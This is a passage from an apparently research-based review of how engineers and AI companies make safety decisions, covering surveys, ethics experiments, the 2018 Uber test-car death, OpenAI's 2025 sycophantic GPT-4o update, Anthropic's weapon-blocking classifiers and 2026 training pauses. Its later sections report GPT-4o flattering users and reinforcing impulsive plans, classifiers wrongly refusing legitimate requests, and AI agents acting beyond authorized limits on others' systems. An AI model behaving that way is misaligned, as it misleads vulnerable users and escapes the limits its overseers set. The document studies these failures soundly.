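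The interviews by Ahlawat and colleagues between February and July 2023 show how part of this change happened. At first, some companies made ethics reviews optional, and specialists had to go "banging on virtual doors" to get product teams to take part. The reviews later became compulsory, with support from senior leaders. Reviewers could then ask for essential changes before a release and leave slower improvements for later versions. A few people in the study by Ali and colleagues described a procedure that starts earlier. The product team fills in an assessment at the beginning of development, and a committee must approve any product the assessment marks as a "sensitive use".

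A mandatory review makes it easier to raise a question, because an engineer no longer has to volunteer it or find a sympathetic expert. But the review still depends on what its designers thought to ask. If they were all interested in fairness, they might not ask what happens when the system refuses someone in an emergency.

The law can strengthen a specialist's position too. A practitioner interviewed by Orr and Davis said that regulation lets a chief executive accept a moral demand without justifying it to shareholders. Specialists interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues used existing or expected rules to argue for changes, and those interviewed by Ali and colleagues thought regulation would make leaders take the work more seriously. Deng and colleagues report that even the prospect of regulation has led companies to create policies and hire staff.

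The trend is somewhat uncertain because most of the studies are based on interviews with different people at different companies. Once companies have created specialist jobs, researchers can also find and interview the people who hold them, which makes the jobs look more common. Vaast avoided some of this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought that AI ethics had come to be treated as more important, but their perceptions may differ from what their companies did.

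Even with procedures in place, responsible AI work is not a secure priority at companies. More than 120 of the 161 studies in the review report that it loses out to other development, and studies from 2024 and 2025 still report this. Practitioners describe understaffed teams and deadlines that allow only a superficial check. Startups have particular difficulty because they have less money and are often struggling to survive.

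These findings can hold even as procedures grow, because a company can require a review without giving reviewers enough time or the power to delay a launch. The review by Deng and colleagues includes a few studies of finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws already apply. Companies in these fields often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely supplied staff with the expertise to do it. Engineers at such companies have to meet the testing requirement and still work out alone what a fair result would be.

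### Whether to release a model at all

Few researchers have studied who decides at the companies building the most capable models. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, provide a little evidence about one such decision. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 researchers, including seven who worked at frontier companies and four who had done so before. They asked whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research or keep them for their own use.

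Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep these models internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or that companies would do some of each, for example by selling a weaker version. These figures are rough. Field and colleagues used an AI model to sort the answers, and they report in their abstract a count of 17 of 25 for a more broadly worded expectation about internal use.

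The participants' reasons were largely commercial. Twelve mentioned that a release would help competitors, and ten mentioned that a company might prefer to spend its limited computing power on its own research. Six mentioned security or the danger of powerful capabilities spreading. But ten thought the need for revenue and investment would push companies towards a release.

These are predictions, mostly by people who would not make the decision, so they do not show how any company has decided. But they point to a gap in the procedures described above. Many ethics reviews take place when a product team wants to release something, so a model kept inside the company may never get one unless there is a separate rule for internal use. Participants who expected internal use worried about this loss of outside scrutiny.

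### Lack of knowledge or lack of authority

People may make poor decisions because they lack knowledge or because they can't act on what they know. *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job* offers some evidence for a lack of knowledge. Madaio, Kapania and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 AI practitioners and 24 people who had developed training for practitioners. Most participants had learned about responsible AI at work, and many had taught themselves.

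Practitioners in a study by Madaio and colleagues searched company files, read research papers and followed experts on social media, but many worried about whether the information was reliable. Newcomers might not know what to search for. One participant pointed out that their company had used the terms "fairness", "human-centered ML" and "responsible AI" at different times. The available courses tended to teach people how to calculate measures, use software tools and follow company procedures, and participants wanted more help understanding how a system might harm people. The researchers recruited practitioners who already had some experience with responsible AI, so other engineers probably know less.

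Such gaps can lead to bad decisions. In a 2023 study that Deng and colleagues review, Balayn and colleagues found that many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software package without understanding them, then used selected measures to argue that their model was fair.

The specialists' accounts suggest that they lacked authority. They had often found a problem and recommended a change that the product team declined to make. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80 percent of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a single ignored recommendation puts an auditor in the 80 percent, and some of the recommendations may have been mistaken.

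The choice of interviewees affects which explanation looks stronger. Specialists know the subject but have little power, so they will naturally see lack of authority as the main problem. Griffin and colleagues interviewed ordinary developers and blamed a lack of skill. Each group may be right about the questions it sees. Lack of knowledge probably matters more for questions that never leave the engineering team, and lack of authority for those that reach a specialist.

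Counting studies does not help separate a lack of expertise from a lack of priority. Of the 161 papers in the review, more than 120 report the first and more than 120 report the second, so at least 81 must report both. The same behaviour can also fit either explanation. A practitioner who presents only the flattering fairness measures may not understand the others, or may understand them and want to meet a deadline.

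Companies could keep better records by logging each concern, who raised it, what that person recommended, who made the decision and why. Outside experts could then judge the recommendations without knowing the outcomes, to avoid hindsight bias. If managers often overruled sound warnings, that would point to a lack of authority, while frequent mistaken diagnoses would point to a lack of knowledge. The log would omit any problem that nobody noticed or dared to mention, so the experts would also have to test the products.

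An experiment would give a clearer answer. A large company could randomly assign its product teams to receive training, a specialist with the power to delay a launch, both, or neither. Independent testers would count the serious faults left in each product at launch. They would also have to record side effects such as delays and wrongful refusals, because a specialist could remove most faults by blocking nearly everything. If training reduced faults only in teams with such a specialist, knowledge would matter but be of little use without authority.

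## What surveys and experiments show

An experiment on that scale would be expensive, and researchers' experiments on programmers have been much smaller. Surveys cost less and reach more people, but they record what people say they value, which may not match what they choose at work.

### What practitioners say they value

Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, examined whether people who build AI want the same things from it as everyone else. They surveyed 743 people representative of the US population, 755 crowdworkers (who do small paid tasks online, such as labelling data) and 175 AI practitioners. They dropped anyone who failed more than one attention check, leaving 516, 607 and 140 respectively.

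Participants first picked the five values they considered most important from the list of twelve that Roberts and Zarrin later used in their interviews. Among the general public, 76 percent picked safety, and more than 60 percent picked each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners spread their choices more widely, picking safety and performance less often than the public did, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often.

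When participants rated how much each value mattered for a particular system, practitioners rated fairness slightly lower than the public did, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in background such as gender, race and politics. They also rated safety, privacy, accountability and transparency lower. The gap on safety was small, roughly a quarter of one step on a five-step scale. Fairness ranked higher on practitioners' list mainly because they rated most of the other values lower too, so the ranking doesn't mean that they care more about fairness than the public does.

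Finally, participants had to choose between conflicting values. One question described developers who might have to limit people's choices and control to reduce harm, and asked, "Should they prioritize safety or people's autonomy?" Some participants saw the values in the opposite order, to avoid biasing the results. All three groups put safety ahead of both autonomy and transparency.

The trade-off between fairness and performance divided people most. The public split almost evenly, while practitioners leaned more towards fairness. Politics accounts for part of this difference, since 52 percent of the practitioners described themselves as liberal, compared with 26 percent of the public. The difference was not statistically significant in an analysis that controlled for politics and other background characteristics. The type of system mattered more. Participants favoured performance in a system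 that predicts disease and fairness in one that screens loan applicants.

The practitioners may not be typical of their profession. The researchers recruited 156 of the 175 through an open call on Twitter, and people who volunteer for a survey about values may care more about fairness than other engineers do.

Knowing that someone is a practitioner also does little to help predict their answers. The type of system, the person's group and all the background questions together account for about 8 percent of the variation in safety ratings and 3 to 8 percent of the variation in the forced choices. Most of the disagreement is between individuals with similar backgrounds.

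Jakesch and colleagues took the five conflicts in their forced choices from earlier research. The two that involved safety set it against autonomy and transparency, and none set it against performance, speed or cost. An engineer who sets a chatbot's filter has to trade safety against usefulness, and the broad agreement on putting safety first might not hold if respondents were asked about that trade-off.

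### Why rankings differ between surveys

Other researchers have asked about priorities in different ways, which makes the results hard to compare. In the survey by Gao and colleagues, practitioners rated safety concerns one at a time and gave even the lowest-rated one a high score. People can call everything important when they rate each item separately, whereas picking five values out of twelve forces them to leave some out. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), a study of consumers, showed people two AI systems at a time, each with several ethical attributes, so someone who wanted an attribute of one system might have to give up an attribute of the other.

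The same opinions can produce different rankings depending on the survey method. In a hypothetical group of 100 engineers, 60 rate safety 5 and fairness 4, and the other 40 rate safety 3 and fairness 5. If a researcher asks for the single most important value, safety ranks first by 60 to 40. If the researcher averages the ratings, fairness ranks first by 4.4 to 4.2, because the minority prefers fairness by two points and the majority prefers safety by only one.

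How a survey defines safety also matters. Jakesch and colleagues planned to ask about "non-maleficence", the ethicists' term for avoiding harm, but people in early trials did not understand it, so the researchers replaced it with "safety". They described a safe system as one that works reliably and whose developers try to prevent physical, emotional and psychological harm. An engineer who thinks of safety as stopping criminals from misusing a model might answer differently.

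Engineers in other countries might respond differently. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues review, about 130 included participants from the United States and only nine included anyone from Asia.

Knowing exactly how engineers rank their values would not reliably predict their decisions. *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025) reports that personal values strongly influence decisions, but that organizational factors, economic pressure and regulation often prevent people from acting on those values. Experiments can measure such decisions more directly than surveys can.

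### A code of ethics and eleven dilemmas

None of the developers Griffin interviewed named a code of ethics as a source of help. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether showing developers a code of ethics changes what they choose. The ACM (Association for Computing Machinery) is a large professional society.

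The researchers began with interviews about real ethical decisions, but concluded that people might not remember any or might not want to discuss them. They therefore wrote *vignettes* (short invented cases), many of them based on questions programmers had posted online. They drafted 21 and kept 11, favouring those that divided a trial group of students, because people can decide easy cases without a code. In one, a developer can either stay late at the office or download the data to a personal hard drive and continue working at home.

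The participants were 63 students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. They all imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. For each vignette, participants chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

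Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 vignettes, for either students or professionals. In a press release from NC State (2018), Murphy-Hill said the team was "unable to find any effect" of the code on developers' decisions, which does not rule out an effect.

The results support the narrower claim. The largest gap came from a vignette about intellectual property, in which 71 percent of the professionals who saw the code chose the first action, compared with 50 percent of those who did not. The researchers made 22 comparisons, and one or two large gaps among that many can easily occur by chance. Students showed almost no gap on the same vignette, at 45 and 47 percent.

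The study was also too small to detect a modest effect. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, it had about an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 27 percentage points on a vignette that split the comparison group evenly. It would usually miss a shift of 10 or 15 points, although a code that led one developer in ten to choose better would be well worth having.

The comparison group had also heard that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested whether seeing the code once, briefly, adds anything to such a general statement. It did not test a code that an employer enforces, which is the kind that made a difference in the meta-analysis Mittelstadt cites.

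The null result has some support elsewhere. McNamara and colleagues modelled their work on a 1998 study in which Cleek and Leonard found no significant effect of corporate codes on business students. However, several studies in other fields found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code.

One vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars kept pollution within legal limits only when they detected an official test. Nineteen of the 63 students said afterwards that they had recognized the story, and none of those 19 chose to build the cheating software. The published counts imply that 12 of the other 44 students chose to build it, as did 42 of the 105 professionals. Only one professional mentioned the scandal.

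McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may make better decisions if they see how their choices resemble notorious cases. This is similar to casuistry, with Volkswagen as the settled case used for comparison. But the researchers did not randomly assign which participants would recognize the Volkswagen story, and students who follow news about engineering scandals may have been more careful anyway.

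### Flawed data, a reminder and a guide

In another experiment, *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) examined what programmers built instead of asking what they would do. They had about 400 programmers each write an algorithm to predict people's mathematical ability from information on a job application, then apply it to 20,000 new people. The researchers had everyone's real test scores, so they could measure the errors. They could also change only an applicant's gender and see whether the prediction changed.

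Most of the programmers were beginners. About 80 percent were university students who did the task as graded homework for a machine-learning course, and half of these students had worked for eight months or less. *Biased Programmers?*, the experiment's public registration (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), set a target of 200 hired developers, but the team recruited only 60 freelancers.

The researchers randomly assigned each programmer to one of four conditions. The control group received training data with a realistic flaw, a sample that misrepresented women. The table compares the other conditions with this group, except where noted.

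| What the programmers received | Effect |
|---|---|
| Representative data | Less biased predictions. About a third of the benefit arose because programmers put in more effort |
| Flawed data and a simple reminder about bias | More accurate predictions, mainly because errors were less scattered rather than less biased |
| Flawed data, the reminder and a technical guide to correcting the data | Less bias from programmers who understood the guide. Most did not follow it, and ended up with worse algorithms than programmers who had only the reminder |

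The researchers also varied the pass mark and the extra credit within every condition. These incentives had more effect on programmers with representative data, probably because extra work achieves more when the data is good.

An algorithm can become more accurate without becoming fairer, which makes the reminder's effect easy to misread. Suppose an algorithm underrates women by 4 points on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of 6. Its mean squared error, a common measure of inaccuracy, is 4² + 6² = 52. A programmer who tests the algorithm more carefully might reduce the standard deviation to 4, which lowers the mean squared error to 4² + 4² = 32, but the algorithm would still underrate women by 4 points on average.

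The result for the technical guide is also hard to interpret. The researchers assigned the guide at random, but the programmers who understood it may have been more skilled to begin with and might have produced fairer algorithms without it.

Even so, the result bears on whether engineers lack knowledge or authority. Most of these programmers did not follow the correct instructions they were given, although they had complete control over their algorithms and no manager could overrule them. A company that sends its engineers a document about a safety problem should probably not expect much from the document alone.

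Cowgill and colleagues also compared programmers and found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or people with low scores on a test of unconscious gender bias wrote less biased algorithms. But two men were more likely to make the same errors than a man and a woman were, so averaging predictions from a man and a woman gave better results than averaging predictions from two men. This gives some support to Roberts and Zarrin's advice to build mixed teams, although the finding concerns errors in predicting test scores, not ways of reasoning about ethics.

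The researchers graded every algorithm on people who represented the whole population, so correcting the bias in the data would also improve the grade. The programmers therefore did not face a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. The experiment can show whether programmers notice and fix a flaw when doing so is in their interest, but not how much accuracy they would give up to treat women fairly.

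### Noticing a problem and deciding what to do

*Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020) distinguishes between noticing an ethical problem, working out its details, and judging what to do about it. Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers a request from an imaginary chain of jewellery stores for software that would detect customers' faces and, later, recognize repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. The request came with 171 sample photographs, of which 71 percent appeared to show men and 89 percent white people.

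Eleven of the engineers, chosen at random, also received a *datasheet*, a plain-language document describing a dataset's origin, contents and limits. According to this one, the photographs came from a website with mostly white and male users, and the people in them may not have agreed to their publication. The engineers thought aloud for about 25 minutes as they planned the work. Boyd then asked increasingly direct questions, ending with whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues.

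| When engineers first raised an ethical problem | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| While working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The engineer who never raised a problem had the datasheet but did not read it. One of the engineers who did read it dismissed several sections as irrelevant to the task, then reached a statement that nobody had analysed how using the photographs might affect the people in them and said, "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable."

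Seven of the 11 people in the datasheet group spoke up while working, compared with four of the 12 in the other group. This is encouraging, but a difference this large could easily be luck. If the datasheet had no effect and all 11 people who spoke up would have done so anyway, random assignment would still have put seven or more of them in the datasheet group about 15 percent of the time. Only four of the seven raised their first problem while reading the datasheet. The sessions also took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when engineers may have been unusually alert to racial bias.

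The direct question may have been more effective than the datasheet. Eight engineers had not raised any problem before Boyd asked it, and seven of them then named one. People asked about ethics will try to find something to say, so some of the seven may not have noticed a problem until then. But asking a team what could go wrong takes only a minute, and nearly everyone in this study had an answer.

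Some engineers changed their minds while working out the details. One was comfortable with software that recognized only repeat offenders until realizing that the list would probably come from the police and might reflect their biases.

Engineers who noticed the same risk made different decisions. One worried that a false alarm could bring the police and endanger an innocent customer's life, and asked whether saving a $500 ring was worth that risk. Another was willing to accept more false alarms because a missed thief would cost the store more. They disagreed about where to set the cut-off, as engineers might with the chatbot's filter. A better datasheet could not settle this, because they disagreed about how much each mistake matters, not about what the photographs showed.

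The sessions provide more evidence about noticing problems than about judgement. Boyd observed more attempts to understand the problem than decisions about what to do, and nobody had to build the system or tell a client they wouldn't build it.

### More recent studies

An experiment by Ferman and Finamor (2025) gives stronger evidence about why people miss problems, although it had nothing to do with ethics. They worked with a large international economic organization that was recruiting researchers, and set up part of its coding test so that applicants who made a certain simple mistake would randomly get either a normal-looking result or a surprising one. Applicants were almost 20 percent more likely to find the mistake if the result was surprising.

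The same habit could affect safety testing. An engineer who expects a filter to work will probably look for errors after a bad test result but accept a good one without checking. NASA's engineers did something similar when they treated a flight with little O-ring damage as proof that a repair had worked. A team could guard against this by deciding which checks to run before it sees any results.

Training studies report large gains. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), groups discussed ethical choices in technology design with AI agents. Participants' scores rose by 1.43 standard deviations for awareness of ethical issues and by 1.28 for ethical reasoning. These gains are very large for a training exercise, but the study tested the same people before and after, and anyone who has just spent a session discussing ethics knows which answers will score well on the second test. Neither score measures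 whether participants would design a product differently months later.

None of these newer studies repeats the older experiments, so they neither confirm nor overturn the earlier results. One later study, *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, returns to datasheets. Researchers interviewed 14 practitioners at one company and had them answer questions from a datasheet. This helps show what writing a datasheet is like, but it does not test Boyd's result, which concerned engineers who read a finished one.

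The older results probably apply best to the kind of work the researchers studied. Jakesch and colleagues asked about systems that predict or recommend, and Cowgill's programmers built a predictor. All three experiments took place before ChatGPT, so none involved a model that answers open-ended questions from the public.

### Choices without consequences

In most of these studies, participants lost nothing by choosing the safer or more ethical option. A survey respondent who puts safety ahead of autonomy doesn't have to remove a feature that customers like, and a developer who refuses to write cheating software in a hypothetical scenario doesn't have to refuse a real manager. This probably makes people look more cautious than they are at work. If so, it is even more worrying that 40 percent of the professionals in the study by McNamara and colleagues chose to write the software.

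Participants in two of the experiments did have something at stake. Cowgill's students wanted a good grade, and Ferman and Finamor's applicants wanted a job. But both groups helped themselves by getting the work right. An engineer who makes a filter stricter may protect strangers while making the product less popular and delaying its launch. Nobody in these experiments faced that kind of conflict.

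Safety is also harder to measure than fairness. Cowgill and colleagues could compare predictions for men and women across 20,000 people, and a systematic difference would show up in the averages. Harm from a chatbot's answers may be very rare. If one harmful request in 10,000 leads to a death, as in the earlier invented example, an experimenter could review thousands of answers and see no difference between a careful engineer and a careless one.

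Researchers would therefore have to judge engineers on something other than the harm itself, such as their mistakes on a set of test requests or the reasons they give. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, includes an exercise that suggests how judging their reasons might work. Participants play engineers on a pilot transport project in a European city. They choose how the system should route its vehicles, when a remote operator should step in and which safety measures to adopt, and they justify each choice. Independent judges could score those justifications, but participants would still be choosing without a customer, a budget or a launch date.

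## What published records of decisions show

Engineers with customers, budgets and launch dates seldom let outsiders watch them make decisions. Some of their decisions have become public through official investigations or companies' own accounts. Investigators can demand data and contradict the people involved, whereas companies choose what to disclose. Companies also have little reason to write about decisions that turned out well and went unnoticed, so most published cases are failures or alarms.

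### A one-second delay in Uber's test cars

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental automated driving system. The operator in the driver's seat was there to take over if necessary, but she was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show.

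*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a trade-off much like the one in a chatbot's filter. A car that brakes hard for every possible danger will often brake unnecessarily, and sudden braking can itself cause a crash. Other vehicles rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times between September 2016 and March 2018, but that count does not show how many of the crashes followed unnecessary braking.

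Uber told investigators that it wanted to prevent extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms. It had given the system these rules for emergencies:

1. An emergency was any situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking.
2. The system then held back from braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during this second, but no alert told her that it had begun.
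3. If the danger remained and braking up to the limit could still prevent a collision, the car braked up to the limit.
4. If even that could not prevent a collision, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It did not brake hard to make the collision less severe.

The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. But Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, and the software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier movements, so it kept predicting that she would stay out of the car's way. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. After the one-second delay, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

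Removing the delay alone would have done little to prevent her death. The car could no longer stop in time without exceeding its braking limit, so under the rules it would still have sounded an alert and slowed gradually. The alert would have come at about the moment the operator looked up anyway.

A rough calculation from the NTSB's speed data shows that the car would have hit the pedestrian at about 18 mph if it had braked at the full 7 metres per second squared as soon as the system recognized the emergency. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and with that limit the car would still have been going more than 30 mph. Each setting made a false alarm less dangerous, but together they left the car almost no way to respond to a real emergency that it recognized late.

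### The safeguards behind the delay

Uber could justify these settings only if something else protected pedestrians, and its main safeguard was the operator. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. While the car was moving on this trip, the operator spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone.

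Her behaviour was extreme, but research in aviation, air traffic control and industry has found that people monitor automation badly, especially if it seldom fails. Investigators call this *automation complacency*. It makes human monitoring a less effective safeguard as the system becomes more reliable.

Uber had some evidence of the problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phone use, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. It probably missed others, because supervisors rarely checked the videos from the cameras that faced the operators, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation.

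Uber had removed other safeguards. Its test cars originally carried a second person, who recorded unusual events and could also watch the road. In autumn 2017, Uber installed a tablet that made the recording easier and cut the crew to one, which let it run more cars. Uber also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

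Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its standard system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research in Britain repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or hit it much more slowly.

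Each of Uber's decisions had a sensible reason. The NTSB accepts that briefly delaying braking may be reasonable in an experimental system, but points out that the risk depends on what other protection is in place. An engineer who accepted the delay because two people would be watching the road needed to reconsider it when there was only one.

Nobody at Uber had the sole job of asking such questions. The NTSB attributes the decisions to the company rather than to particular engineers, but its account of the organization helps explain them. The group had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also acted as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management, so one person was responsible for both running the tests and judging their risks.

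The federal government had no mandatory safety standards for automated driving or emergency braking, so switching off Volvo's system did not violate any. Arizona expected developers to obey existing laws but set no further safety requirements for test cars with a person inside.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight. This ranking is open to question because the NTSB itself concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation. A plan that relied on one person to do it for hours was likely to fail eventually, whoever the operator was.

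Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed nine months later, after internal and external reviews. By then it had put a second person back in the car, installed cameras that detected when the driver looked away, and set up a separate safety department. Any employee could now ask for a halt to testing. Uber had also worked with Volvo to keep the standard braking system on, resolving the technical conflict that had justified disabling it.

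Uber removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, whereas the cars in Tempe had gone up to 45 mph. Testing at lower speeds and in less varied conditions made the trade-off easier, and false alarms may increase at 45 mph.

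### Good test results and uneasy testers

Uber knew that its system could miss a pedestrian, but in April 2025 OpenAI released an update with a danger that none of its pre-launch tests measured. The update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered users and reinforced their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, which could harm someone in poor mental health. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

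OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came about. Developers train such a model partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals can reward qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users, and the developers choose how to weight them. The weighted score therefore shapes how the model behaves, in addition to ranking finished options.

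For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made other changes, including some to how the model uses its memory of a user. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The evidence before launch pointed in different directions:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good.
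- A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.
- Some of the experts who spend time talking to each new model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's published description of how its models should behave discourages it. But its launch process did not test for sycophancy, and the experts did not name it as the problem; some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI also had no settled rule for what to do when experts' impressions conflicted with the numbers. It trusted the numbers and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The company writes "we" throughout, so it is unclear who made the decision and whether the experts took part.

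The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed, because training had pushed the model towards answers that users approve of, and the trial measured nearly the same thing. OpenAI would probably have got this favourable result whether or not the update was safe, since users might well have given a thumbs-up to a model that praised their reckless plans. The experts' unease was vague, but it was more independent of the training, so it deserved more weight than a vague complaint usually gets.

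OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. That night the company changed the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI also changed its launch rules. Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can now block a launch even if the user trial looks good and the only evidence of the problem is indirect or comes from testers' impressions. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and, for some updates, an early trial with volunteers.

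The new rule makes it easier for an uneasy tester to stop a launch, but someone must still decide how many testers have to object and how strongly. If one person's doubt were enough, the rule would produce false alarms. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it would help to know whether testers had felt uneasy about the others too.

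The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good engineering report on a service failure. The second explanation is more useful because it describes the evidence against the launch as well as the evidence for it, though OpenAI still chose which details to include.

### Safeguards for a danger nobody had confirmed

Anthropic also had inconclusive evidence about a new model in May 2025, but it already had a written rule for that case. Its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required stronger safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was far enough below a danger threshold.

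*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stronger safeguards Anthropic introduced with its model Claude Opus 4. They are meant to stop people from using the model to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to stop anyone from stealing its *weights*, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run it.

Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed this protection. It had decided that its previous model did not, but had warned that a later one soon might. It called its decision to apply the safeguards anyway "proactive" and said its policy allowed it to err on the side of caution. But Anthropic also described the policy as requiring the safeguards unless it could place the model well below the threshold, so the decision was probably less voluntary than "proactive" suggests.

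The main safeguard is a set of *classifiers*, programs that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous information. They need what Anthropic describes as a moderate amount of extra computing power, and they may occasionally block a user's legitimate request. These mistaken blocks probably affect chemists and biologists most, because their ordinary questions are closest to dangerous ones.

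A reader can't work out from "occasionally" how many refusals Anthropic was willing to accept. The word could describe classifiers that wrongly block one in 100,000 harmless requests or one in 1,000. At a hypothetical service that receives 10 million harmless requests a day, those rates would mean 100 or 10,000 wrongful refusals a day.

Anthropic tried to limit the classifiers' drawbacks by aiming them at extended help with the whole process of making a weapon, not at single facts that are easy to find, such as the chemical formula for sarin. It also exempts some users from the classifiers' restrictions. Both measures fit Beauchamp and Childress's conditions that a departure from a principle should go no further than necessary and that the people responsible should limit the damage. But someone has to choose which users to trust with the exemption, which is another decision without an obvious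 answer.

Anthropic's security measures also burden its own staff. The company uses more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorize access to the weights. It also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are so large, this limit gives the company time to notice a theft. At 10 megabytes a second, for instance, copying one terabyte takes about 28 hours. Employees with a good reason to move large files presumably have to wait as well.

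Anthropic's pre-release tests suggested that the classifiers would greatly reduce jailbreaking. It is much harder to tell whether they have prevented any real harm, because few people try to build such weapons and an unsuccessful attempt may leave no trace.

From the start, Anthropic said that it might remove or adjust the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. But the company runs and interprets the tests, and it also writes the policy. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with a new version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which no longer contains an earlier pledge to pause.

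### Pauses and restarts in 2026

The safeguards for Opus 4 let Anthropic release the model on schedule. In the summer of 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI took the more disruptive step of interrupting their training and testing.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, then used only internally, that was trained to work on difficult tasks for long periods, which gives it more opportunities to do something unwanted. OpenAI paused access after employees saw failures that its pre-release tests did not cover. Before restoring limited access, it used the failures to design new tests, began to monitor the whole course of a task, improved the model's training, and gave users more control. If OpenAI had waited for a release review to look for problems, it might have learned of these failures much later.

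That summer, both companies also disclosed that their agents had acted outside authorized limits, in some cases on computer systems belonging to others.

OpenAI was then developing a model called Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said on 7 August that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, the most serious level in its safety framework. The framework, first published in 2023, required OpenAI to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. Astra had not taken part in the earlier incident, so the company was acting on a test of the model's abilities.

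OpenAI announced broader pauses later in August. It said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its training environments and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check the safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that many research projects involving Astra or hacking remained paused until they could meet a stricter security standard.

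Anthropic at first seemed to take a different course. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in mid-August Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Two weeks later, Anthropic described its own response to the incidents in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that this made Anthropic the second of the leading AI companies to disclose such a pause.

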